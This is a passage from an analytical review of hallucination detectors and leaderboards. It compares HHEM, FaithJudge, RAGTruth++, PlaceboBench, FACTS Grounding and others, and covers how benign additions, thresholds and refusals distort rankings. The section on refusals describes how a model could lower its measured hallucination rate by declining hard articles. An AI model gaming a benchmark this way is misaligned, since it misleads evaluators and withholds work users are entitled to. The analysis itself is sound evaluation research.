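FaithJudge helps most with data-to-text. On the other tasks, the gap between the two prompts is much smaller than on *FaithBench*. Both prompts do reasonably well here because nobody selected these answers for difficulty. The rates still depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Tamber and colleagues had other models judge the same 511 responses from o3-mini-high, using the same human annotations, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94.

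HHEM scored only 64.4% on *RAGTruth*'s summaries, although Vectara had included the dataset's training portion in HHEM's own training.

All these figures assume that the human labels are right, but *RAGTruth*'s original labels turned out to be very incomplete. Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, published a second annotation of 408 of its answers as *ragtruth-plus-plus* (usually written RAGTruth++). The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a detector that found one of the 779 additional spans would often have lost points for a false alarm.

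Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on the new labels, including their own, RT4CHART. It uses a judge model to break an answer into claims and compare each claim with overlapping chunks of the source. The judge then rereads the whole source in case the evidence for a claim is spread over several chunks. In their example, a company's policy describes a 14-day free trial, and an answer adds that the trial includes priority email support. The policy never mentions email support, so the claim is baseless, and one baseless claim is enough to flag the whole answer. An unsupported claim counts as a violation even if it is true.

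The table gives each detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, and its recall, the share of hallucinated answers it flagged.

| Detector on RAGTruth++ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 100% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly for unsupported spans | 86% | 63% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 85% | 72% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 81% | 98% |

Every answer HHEM flagged was hallucinated, but it missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinated answers. A small, cheap model given a single prompt found more than twice as many, so most of RT4CHART's advantage over HHEM does not depend on RT4CHART's elaborate procedure.

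Yu and colleagues also relabeled the full *RAGTruth* test set of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as before. HHEM's recall on this version was 61%, but the mix of tasks and the annotation method were different. A language model compared its own verdicts with the old labels, and two of the researchers reviewed only the 1,546 answers where they disagreed. Errors that the model shared with the original annotators would normally have remained, which favors detectors built on similar models. RAGTruth++ is the fairer test of RT4CHART because another group made the labels.

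Older summary datasets have the same problem. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two of them, with a prompt that defined a hallucination as information the article does not support. Two of the researchers then reviewed a sample of the disagreements. In 44 cases, both models had flagged a summary that the original annotators accepted, and the reviewers agreed with the models' labels in 43. The reviewers could see the models' explanations during the review, which probably swayed them. Even so, some of a detector's apparent false alarms must be real unsupported additions that the original annotators missed.

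### HHEM's 88% on the summaries of R1

HHEM's failures on *FaithBench* and RAGTruth++ contrast with Vectara's earlier result, in which it matched annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and a plain judge did so on 14%. The results can be reconciled because the tests differ in how they calculate accuracy, how the researchers chose the summaries, and whether benign additions count.

The 88% is ordinary accuracy on a sample of 46 hallucinated summaries and only 4 faithful ones. HHEM made six mistakes, and based on the published figures, up to three of them could be false alarms, so its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 93%. The 70% agreement on V3's summaries corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 61% to 64%, a narrower range because 31 of those summaries were faithful. This is about the same as HHEM's score on *RAGTruth* summaries.

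Vectara's test favored HHEM because most of the R1 summaries in its sample were ones that HHEM had already flagged. Bao and colleagues used passages on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed, which put HHEM at a disadvantage by including many hallucinations it had missed.

The plain judge did badly because it accepted most of R1's benign additions, which Vectara counted as errors. Tamber and colleagues left benign summaries out of their scores, so accepting them didn't lower a judge's score. This explanation also fits the success of GPT-4o mini on RAGTruth++, where it was prompted to identify unsupported spans and not just to give a general verdict.

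It is less clear whether HHEM is better at catching benign additions. Bao and colleagues' scores for HHEM imply that it flagged about 56 of the 750 *FaithBench* summaries. By the estimates above, about 35 of these were unwanted or consistent under Tamber and colleagues' labels, which leaves about 20 of the 151 that were benign or questionable. HHEM thus flagged roughly 14% of that group and 8% of the unwanted summaries. The numbers are small and come from rounded scores, but they suggest that HHEM isn't especially good at finding benign additions, at least in hard cases. It seems to treat them much like other hallucinations, whereas FaithJudge flags them half as often as the others.

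### How benign additions change the measured gap

This matters when comparing models. Suppose model A makes harmful errors in 4% of its summaries and only benign additions in another 20%, while model B makes harmful errors in 4% and only benign additions in another 4%. The two models are equally harmful. Now suppose two detectors that never raise false alarms assess both models.

| Detector | Model A | Model B | Gap | Ratio |
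|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of harmful errors and 70% of benign additions | 16.8% | 5.6% | 11.2 points | 3.0 |
| Catches 70% of harmful errors and 10% of benign additions | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.6 points | 1.5 |

For model A, the first detector reports 0.7 × 4% + 0.7 × 20% = 16.8%, and the other reports 0.7 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.8%. Harmful errors add 2.8 points to every figure in the table, so they don't affect the gap between the models. That gap equals the 16-point difference in benign additions multiplied by the share of benign additions that the detector catches.

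False alarms narrow the measured gap between the models because model B has more faithful summaries that a detector can flag by mistake. If FaithJudge flagged summaries at the same rates as on *FaithBench* (81% of those with unwanted hallucinations, 40% of those with benign ones and 13% of faithful summaries), model A would score about 21% and model B about 17%. False alarms would make up more than half of model B's rate. FaithJudge's false-alarm rate on ordinary summaries is probably lower, but the calculation shows that a low measured hallucination rate may consist mostly of false alarms.

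The ratios in the table resemble those for R1 and V3 (3.7 by HHEM and 1.4 to 1.6 by the judge models), so benign additions could account for the detectors' disagreement. But the resemblance doesn't prove that R1 and V3 make harmful errors equally often. If model A had no extra benign additions but made harmful errors in 6.3% of its summaries instead of 4%, a detector that catches 70% of harmful errors would again show a gap of 1.6 points. Only human labels, or a detector that reliably separates harmful additions from benign ones, could distinguish these cases.

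In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B each produced 36 summaries out of 75 with an unwanted hallucination. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, the totals rose to 62 for Claude and 51 for Llama, and Claude fell from joint third to seventh among the ten models. Neither Claude nor Llama is a reasoning model here, so a tendency to add benign material can arise without training for reasoning.

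### Newer models and long documents

Most of *FaithBench*'s passages are shorter than 400 words, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Users now give models far longer documents, in which the evidence for one sentence may be pages apart. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six automatic metrics on long documents by rewording summaries without changing their meaning and checking whether the scores stayed the same. It also varied how much of the source each metric received. Most metrics benefited from receiving more, but the benefit varied by subject area. A detector that receives too little of the source can mistake a supported claim for an addition because the supporting passage is missing from its input.

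The most relevant test of detectors on recent models is Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. It uses PlaceboBench, a benchmark of 69 questions that healthcare professionals sent to drug information centers. Seven models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, and people marked every unsupported part of the 483 answers. Between 24% and 65% of each model's answers contained a hallucination. The models included Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI-Radar.

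| Detector | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-5.2 as the judge | 62.0% |
| HHEM | 53.6% |

The other three detectors, from Microsoft, Google and the developer of MiniCheck, scored between HHEM and AWS. Microsoft's could not process very long sources, so its result covers only 294 of the answers. Flagging every answer would give an accuracy of about 45%, as Blue Guardrails points out, so flagging none would give about 55%, slightly better than HHEM. Blue Guardrails had set HHEM's threshold to maximize its F1 score, which can lower accuracy by encouraging more flags, but HHEM's result is weak even allowing for this.

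Blue Guardrails created the benchmark and sells the winning detector, so the 94.4% needs independent confirmation. The company also benefits when competitors score badly, but HHEM's poor result agrees with what Tamber and colleagues found. RAGAS did little better with a strong, recent judge model, so replacing an old judge with a newer one may not be enough when the source is long and technical.

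PlaceboBench also suggests that extra material is not always harmless. Opus 4.6 had the highest hallucination rate of the models tested. AI-Radar reports that it tended to invent clinical protocols or tests that the documents did not contain, probably to make its answers more complete. R1 may have called "Weekly Idol" South Korean for a similar reason, but an invented protocol is not benign, because a doctor could act on it.

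There is little other recent evidence. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two human experts on 50 answers to questions from standard datasets. The judge's scores correlated well with the experts' scores (at least 0.77, where 1 is perfect), although the experts agreed much better with each other (0.96). The judge was slightly more lenient than either expert. Fifty answers are enough to reveal a badly broken judge, but too few to establish how often it accepts a particular kind of unsupported addition.

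Many new detectors are still tested only on old outputs. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (September 2026) tests its detector on *RAGTruth*'s answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama. RT4CHART's results come from the same answers, though with better labels.

PlaceboBench therefore comes closest of these tests to validating detectors on human-labeled output from current models, though even Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 now have successors. Six of its seven detectors failed, and the other belongs to the company that ran the test. PlaceboBench also pools the answers of all seven models in its published accuracies and counts every unsupported span as a hallucination, so those accuracies can't show whether a detector catches benign additions by reasoning models. Vectara's 50 annotated summaries from R1 are still the only direct evidence on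 that question.

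## Why hallucination leaderboards rank the same models differently

Vectara's two leaderboards give opposite impressions of reasoning models. In November 2025, Vectara relaunched its Hallucination Leaderboard with more than 7,700 new articles of up to 32,000 tokens each, or roughly 24,000 words. It still uses HHEM for scoring. At launch, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, hallucinated at a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which Vectara describes as thinking models, all had rates above 10%.

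The other board uses FaithJudge, the judge model that receives human annotations of earlier responses to the same source. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists 46 entries as of July 2025. Reasoning models are at the top and make up eight of the eleven best entries, although some of these are the same model at different settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a hallucination rate of 6.26%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.65%, and R1-0528, the May 2025 revision of DeepSeek-R1, 9.78%. The rate for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, is 15.85%.

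Other reasoning models rank lower on the FaithJudge board. OpenAI's o3 has a hallucination rate between 17.8% and 20.6%, depending on how much reasoning effort the user requests, and o4-mini's is between 25.8% and 29.9%. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, has a lower rate than both, at 11.9%. The nine worst entries are all non-reasoning models, but they are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters active at a time. Comparing the average rates of reasoning and non-reasoning models would therefore partly compare large models with small ones.

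### Models that appear on both boards

Most of the models Vectara singled out in November are not on the FaithJudge board at all, so much of the apparent disagreement is between results for different models. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, but Vectara's announcement doesn't specify which version it tested. The August 2025 edition of the old HHEM board is closer in time to the FaithJudge ranking. These four entries are on both, in the same version:

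| Model | HHEM board, August 2025 | FaithJudge board, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

Of the four models, the one HHEM ranks best is the one FaithJudge ranks worst, and vice versa. Four models are too few for a meaningful rank correlation, but Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten models whose summaries people labeled for *FaithBench*. They ranked the ten by the number of summaries in which annotators found any hallucination, including benign ones. Then they counted inversions, which are pairs of models that an automatic ranking puts in the opposite order to the human one.

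Ten models form 45 pairs. The HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of these pairs differently from the human ranking, and FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, is 1 − 2 × 16/45 = 0.29 for HHEM and 1 − 2 × 6/45 = 0.73 for FaithJudge. HHEM's ranking was only a little closer to the human one than a random order would be.

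That comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM. Its ranking came from the whole leaderboard, while the human labels covered only the hard passages of *FaithBench*, and FaithJudge had the annotators' notes on other summaries of those passages. But it shows that two rankings of the same models can differ a great deal.

### Different documents

On the old HHEM board, half the articles had fewer than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. The new board's articles come from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. The low-complexity articles include a first-person article about panic attacks, and the high-complexity ones include an explanation, from an electronic device's manual, of how the states of certain pins set its start-up options. Hallucination rates were consistently higher on the complex articles and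 generally rose with length.

FaithJudge has a smaller and more varied set of 511 tasks. Each model summarizes 72 passages from *FaithBench* and 150 news stories from *RAGTruth*, uses search results to answer 139 questions, and writes overviews of 150 businesses. Tamber and colleagues kept only the *RAGTruth* sources for which annotators had found a hallucination in at least one response from GPT-4, Llama 2 or another model of that generation.

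The mixture matters because models have different weaknesses. Microsoft's phi-4, an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters, and o3 at medium effort have almost the same overall rate on the FaithJudge board, but very different results by task:

| Responses flagged | phi-4 | o3, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| *FaithBench* summaries (72) | 32 | 26 |
| *RAGTruth* news summaries (150) | 12 | 29 |
| Answers to questions (139) | 6 | 13 |
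| Business overviews (150) | 37 | 23 |
| All tasks (511) | 87 (17.0%) | 91 (17.8%) |

o3 looks more than twice as bad as phi-4 on news summaries, but phi-4 looks considerably worse on business overviews. Their overall order depends on an arbitrary choice about how to weight the tasks. Vectara pools all 511 responses, which puts phi-4 ahead. If each of the four tasks counted equally, o3 would be slightly ahead, with 20.0% against 20.4%.

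Some differences in rank are also due to chance. With 511 responses, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The two best models on the FaithJudge board differ by only 2 flagged responses (32 and 34), which is too few to rank one above the other. R1-0528 and GPT-4o differ by 31, which is hard to explain by chance. With more than 7,700 articles, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, and the gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. A larger sample doesn't correct a detector's systematic mistakes, though.

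### Prompts and summary length

Vectara's new prompt forbids the model to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, and FaithJudge's system prompt similarly forbids external knowledge and inferred details. A model that changes "grow house" to "cannabis grow house" therefore violates its instructions on either leaderboard. The hallucination rate partly measures how well a model follows such instructions, and it may not predict what the model does when a user asks for a summary without them.

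The prompts differ more on length. Under FaithJudge's prompt, a summary must be concise and cover the core information, but it has no numerical limit. Vectara's new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the source's length. The median article on the old leaderboard was 217 words long, so the new limit would allow a summary of 43 words. The original R1's summaries on that leaderboard averaged 77 words.

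A longer summary has more claims that could be unsupported. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 15 claims has a 14.0% chance. A leaderboard that counts summaries with at least one unsupported claim would rank a wordy model well below a terse one, even if both make errors at the same rate per claim.

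Vectara's length limit should reduce this effect, but only for models that stay within it. HHEM compares the summary with the article but does not check length, so exceeding the limit does not directly lower a model's score. Neither board gives credit for usefulness. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying some or all of the article, and they treat quality as a separate matter. A model that reports only the most obvious fact in a document would also do well.

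### Detectors, thresholds and benign additions

Vectara attributes the higher rates on its new board to the harder articles, but it also changed the detector. The old board used HHEM-2.1-Open, and the new one uses a commercial version of HHEM. Vectara compared the open version with a commercial successor, HHEM-2.3, on *RAGTruth* summaries grouped by source length. In every group, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries, and the open version caught at most 37.7%.

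Suppose that 10% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination and that neither detector raises false alarms. With those two recall figures, the measured rate for the same model and articles would be 3.8% using the open version and 7.6% using the commercial one. Vectara sells the commercial version, so it has an interest in a large difference, but even a smaller difference would make it unsafe to compare a rate from August 2025 with one from November.

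HHEM's rates also depend on the 0.5 threshold that both of its boards use. For the hallucinated *RAGTruth* summaries, the open version's median score was at least 0.643 in every group, so it classified more than half of them as faithful. HHEM-2.3's median was at most 0.063. Raising the open version's threshold to 0.7 would catch many more hallucinations, but it would also flag more faithful summaries.

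Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each write ten summaries. Model A gets nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.2, and model B gets seven scores of 0.95 and three of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, A has a hallucination rate of 10% and B has 0%. With a threshold of 0.7, A stays at 10% and B rises to 30%. The original R1 resembled A more than B because a minority of its scores were very low.

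FaithJudge gives a verdict without a numerical threshold, but its verdicts depend on what counts as a hallucination. Vectara defines one for this board as any claim, detail or implication that the source contradicts or does not support. That would include benign additions, but FaithJudge flags those only about half as often as unwanted ones. Tamber and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy on the *FaithBench* passages used for the board is 77.6% when benign and questionable summaries count as hallucinated, compared with 84.0% when they left such summaries out.

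This could help explain why R1-0528 ranks so much higher by FaithJudge than by HHEM. If most of its remaining unsupported additions are benign, as they were in the annotated sample from the original R1, FaithJudge would miss many of them. Nobody has published an annotated sample for R1-0528, so this is a guess. Even perfect detectors would not produce a single correct ranking, because the order of the *FaithBench* models depends on which kinds of hallucination are counted.

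FaithJudge's judge, o3-mini-high, is a reasoning model, so it might be lenient towards additions that it would make itself. Tamber and colleagues found no sign that judges simply favor their own responses. o3-mini-high gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model, a better score than its own, and Llama 4 Maverick also put Gemini 2.0 Flash first. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge, it put o3-mini-high narrowly ahead of itself. These checks cover only a few models and would not reveal a more general leniency towards reasoning models. Human labels for a sample of responses from both kinds of model would reveal it.

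### Refusals and the denominator

Leaderboards have to decide how to count a model's refusal to summarize a document. Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate, which is the number of summaries that HHEM flags divided by the number of articles the model summarized. It publishes an answer rate next to the hallucination rate, and acknowledges that a model might lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles.

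For example, a leaderboard might have 800 easy articles and 200 hard ones. A model that hallucinates in 5% of its summaries of easy articles and 30% of its summaries of hard ones would produce 40 + 60 = 100 hallucinated summaries if it summarized everything. A second model with the same hallucination rates that refused to summarize 150 of the hard articles would produce 40 + 15 = 55.

| Treatment of refusals | Model that never refuses | Model that refuses 150 hard articles |
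|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 55/850 = 6.5% |
| Kept in the denominator as harmless | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 55/1,000 = 5.5% |
| Counted as failures | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 205/1,000 = 20.5% |

The second model beats the first under the first two rules and loses badly under the third. The right rule depends on the user. Someone who checks contracts may prefer a refusal to a faulty summary, but someone with a thousand articles to get through will not want 150 of them left unsummarized.

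Vectara limits the problem by including only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its chart of the top 25, but the missing summaries can still change a model's rate. A model that answers 95% of the time and hallucinates in 3.3% of those answers could have a rate anywhere between 3.1% and 8.1% if it had summarized everything. The upper figure assumes a hallucination in every summary it declined to write, which is unlikely.

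Identifying refusals is a problem too. The old board treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, so it would have counted a long apology as a summary. The new prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to use if it can't summarize the text, which is easier to detect.

One model's refusals can change how two other models compare. For an early edition of the old leaderboard, Vectara removed documents that some models had refused to summarize. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as GPT-4 on the remaining documents, but around 0.3% worse on the full set, which both models had summarized.

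FaithJudge is stricter than the HHEM leaderboard. Its judge also flags invalid responses, such as those that don't meaningfully summarize the article, and its leaderboard counts them as hallucinated. A model that often declines to summarize would therefore look better on the HHEM leaderboard than on FaithJudge's.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark handles unhelpful answers more systematically. In the original version, Google DeepMind gave each model 1,719 examples, each containing a system instruction, a document and a user request. Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first decided whether the response adequately addressed the request. If it did not, the response could not count as a success, however accurate it was. The judges then checked whether the document supported the whole response. The final score was the average of the three judges'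 scores across all examples.

A FACTS score is a success rate, and subtracting it from 100 does not give a hallucination rate. If a model gives 80 good answers, 10 unsupported ones and 10 that are faithful but useless, it scores 80. Its hallucination rate is 10%, or 11% if the useless answers are left out.

A second version of the benchmark uses newer judges, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes as significantly improved. Its scores for 15 models, published in December 2025, mostly have margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Six of the models are also on the FaithJudge board, but the FACTS names don't specify the reasoning effort, so "Claude 4 Sonnet" could mean the model with or without thinking.

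| Model | FACTS Grounding score (higher is better) | FaithJudge rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 18.2% to 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 11.9% |
| o3 | 36.2 | 17.8% to 20.6% |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 25.8% to 29.9% |

Here the two boards mostly agree. Spearman's rank correlation, another measure that is 1 for identical orders, is between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on which settings of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are used. With only six models, about one random order in twenty would reach 0.77, so this is modest evidence of agreement. Both boards use large judge models, which may be why they agree better with each other than with HHEM.

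The FACTS scores are harder to reconcile with Vectara's November results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 and GPT-5 scored 69.6, both among the top four of the 15 models. The two leaderboards cover different models, since Cheng and colleagues tested only proprietary ones and some of the best performers on Vectara's board were open, such as IBM's Granite 4. The FACTS screening for unhelpful answers could also favor large models, because a very short, safe summary has a good chance of passing HHEM but may not satisfy a judge that checks whether it does what the user asked.

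Google also has a stake in the outcome, because it developed both the benchmark and three of the four models that score highest on it. The original version used judges from several companies, but Google still chose the documents and requests.

Some reasoning models score higher than ordinary ones, and others score lower. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 45.6, far below GPT-5 but well above o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0, almost 20 points less than GPT-5, even though both are reasoning models. The gap between successive models from one company can evidently be as large as any effect that training for reasoning might have.

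### Two hallucination rates without a supplied document

Some widely quoted hallucination rates have little to do with faithfulness. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which the model must answer from memory. It measures factuality and whether the model abstains when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that many other tests reward guessing, while its main index penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

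The current edition is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer. It can therefore be very high even for a model that knows a great deal. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description implies, the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate would then be 22/32, or about 69%.

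Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The same arithmetic implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly, so it must have abstained far more often than Claude. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. These figures can't be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's board, which is a share of all the summaries it wrote. They also don't show whether a model would add unsupported material to a summary. A model that abstains when it would have to guess a date might still add a memorized date that the source doesn't contain.

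*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, but it isn't given any, so it has to recall them or, in some runs, find them with a web search.

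For the three non-programming subjects, an automatic system takes five claims from each response. For each claim, it first looks for the cited source, then reads it to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a response cites a real paper for the claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim fails the second check because, according to the paper, SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the system judges each response as a whole.

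Taking a fixed number of claims removes some of the advantage of short answers. Without web search, the average hallucination rates were 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with thinking, 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.8% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. With web search, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 38.2% and Claude's to 30.2%, reversing their order. These rates are much higher than Vectara's because the task is much harder. A model can fail by inventing a reference, which is impossible when the only source is the article in the prompt.

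The second check does test whether a source supports a claim, which is close to faithfulness. Fan and colleagues found that unsupported claims were far more common than bad references, and that web search reduced bad references but still left many claims unsupported. But a failed check doesn't show whether the model misread the source or never opened it.

The five benchmarks divide different things by different totals:

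| Benchmark | What the published rate counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM board | Summaries that score below 0.5 | Articles the model summarized |
| FaithJudge board | Responses judged hallucinated or invalid | All 511 tasks |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses that address the request and that the document fully supports | All responses, averaged over the judges |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers from memory | All questions without a correct answer |
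| HalluHard | Claims with a missing or unsupportive source (whole responses for programming) | Claims checked (responses for programming) |

### Comparisons that bear on reinforcement learning

Because the benchmarks use different definitions, comparing a reasoning model's rate on one with an ordinary model's rate on another is meaningless. So is comparing a single model's rates from before and after a leaderboard changed its articles or detector. Even on a single leaderboard, the ten-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models differ in size, generation and training data.

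Pairs that share the same weights are more useful, although they answer a narrower question. The FaithJudge board includes three Claude models with thinking switched on and off:

| Responses flagged out of 511 | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 72 |

Thinking made no difference to two of the models and apparently helped the third. That agrees with Vectara's earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning did not make DeepSeek-V3 less faithful. But switching thinking off doesn't undo reinforcement learning. If that training had made all three models more likely to add material, the effect would be present in both columns.

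Hallucination rates also don't rise or fall consistently with reasoning effort. For o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, the FaithJudge hallucination rate was lowest at medium effort. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced hallucination in GPT models but not in DeepSeek's. Stronger reasoning sometimes increased the risk because it led to longer responses with more claims.

Among the published results, the comparison between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training. Alibaba built both from the same base model and then trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning for reasoning. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, QwQ has the higher overall hallucination rate, 24.7% against 19.2%. All of the excess comes from summaries, where FaithJudge flagged 81 of QwQ's 222 and 46 of Qwen2.5's. The models tied on question answering with 9 flagged responses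 each, and QwQ did slightly better on business overviews, with 36 against 43.

This looks like the pattern that worried people about R1, measured by a different detector. The difference on summaries is too large to be chance, and both models had the same sources and prompts. But QwQ's predecessor, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote summaries three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so length could again be part of the explanation. The two models also had different fine-tuning before or alongside the reinforcement learning, and the FaithJudge board has no pair of versions from immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

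## Reasoning models and ordinary models compared on eight summarization datasets

The leaderboards count the summaries that a detector flags, and many of their documents are news stories. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, averaged faithfulness scores instead and covered more kinds of text. They drew 100 documents from each of eight datasets: news stories (CNN/DM), sets of related news stories (Multi-News), chat messages (SAMSum), Reddit posts, how-to guides (WikiHow), scientific papers (arXiv), book chapters (BookSum) and tables from scientific papers (SciGen).

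Three OpenAI reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, summarized the documents at medium reasoning effort. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, summarized them with the same plain prompt and then with each of eight strategies that make it work in steps. With "summarize in parts", for example, it splits the document into chunks, summarizes each one and merges the results. With "best of three", it writes three summaries and a judge model picks one.

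In the table, BERTScore measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary from the dataset, usually written by a person. SummaC and AlignScore are detectors that compare the summary with its source. Abstractiveness measures how far the summary's wording departs from the source. All four scores are averages over the eight datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts without example summaries.

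| Set-up | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1, chain of thought | 84.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1, extract key sentences, then summarize | 86.1 | 33.8 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4.1, ask and answer questions first | 85.2 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1, cite a source sentence for each claim | 86.1 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
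| GPT-4.1, summarize in parts | 85.1 | 30.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1, plan, then write | 84.9 | 29.5 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1, critique and revise | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1, best of three | 86.2 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| o1 | 83.8 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 32.8 | 69.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 has the highest score on both detectors, and Yuan and Zhang conclude that reasoning models produce the most faithful summaries. But with a plain prompt, GPT-5 is less than a point ahead of GPT-4.1, and o1 and o3 score lower than GPT-4.1. GPT-5's lead is larger when the prompt includes two example summaries, with an AlignScore of 70.0 compared with 57.6 for plain GPT-4.1.

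By contrast, when GPT-4.1 is prompted to reason, four of the eight strategies bring its summaries closer to the references, by up to one point of BERTScore, but all eight lower both faithfulness scores. Across the twelve set-ups, BERTScore and AlignScore correlate at −0.69, which Yuan and Zhang interpret as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness.

### Problems with the AlignScore results

Some of the AlignScore figures can't be right. On CNN/DM, plain GPT-4.1 scores 83.5 and best of three scores 6.4. The three candidate summaries come from the same model and prompt as the plain summary, and the judge picks one partly for its faithfulness, so best of three could hardly turn mostly faithful summaries into almost entirely unfaithful ones. The SummaC score drops by only five points on the same stories. Without CNN/DM, the gap in average AlignScore between plain GPT-4.1 and best of three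 shrinks from about 12 points to 3, and GPT-5 falls slightly behind plain GPT-4.1 (70.2 against 70.6).

Other results look misplaced. The chain-of-thought scores with and without example summaries are identical to the second decimal on all eight datasets, and o1's scores with examples match them exactly on three. On WikiHow, four set-ups, including o1, have AlignScores between 77 and 94, and the other eight score between 38 and 47. With examples in the prompt, most set-ups score in the higher range. Yuan and Zhang may have mixed up some of the results when compiling their tables.

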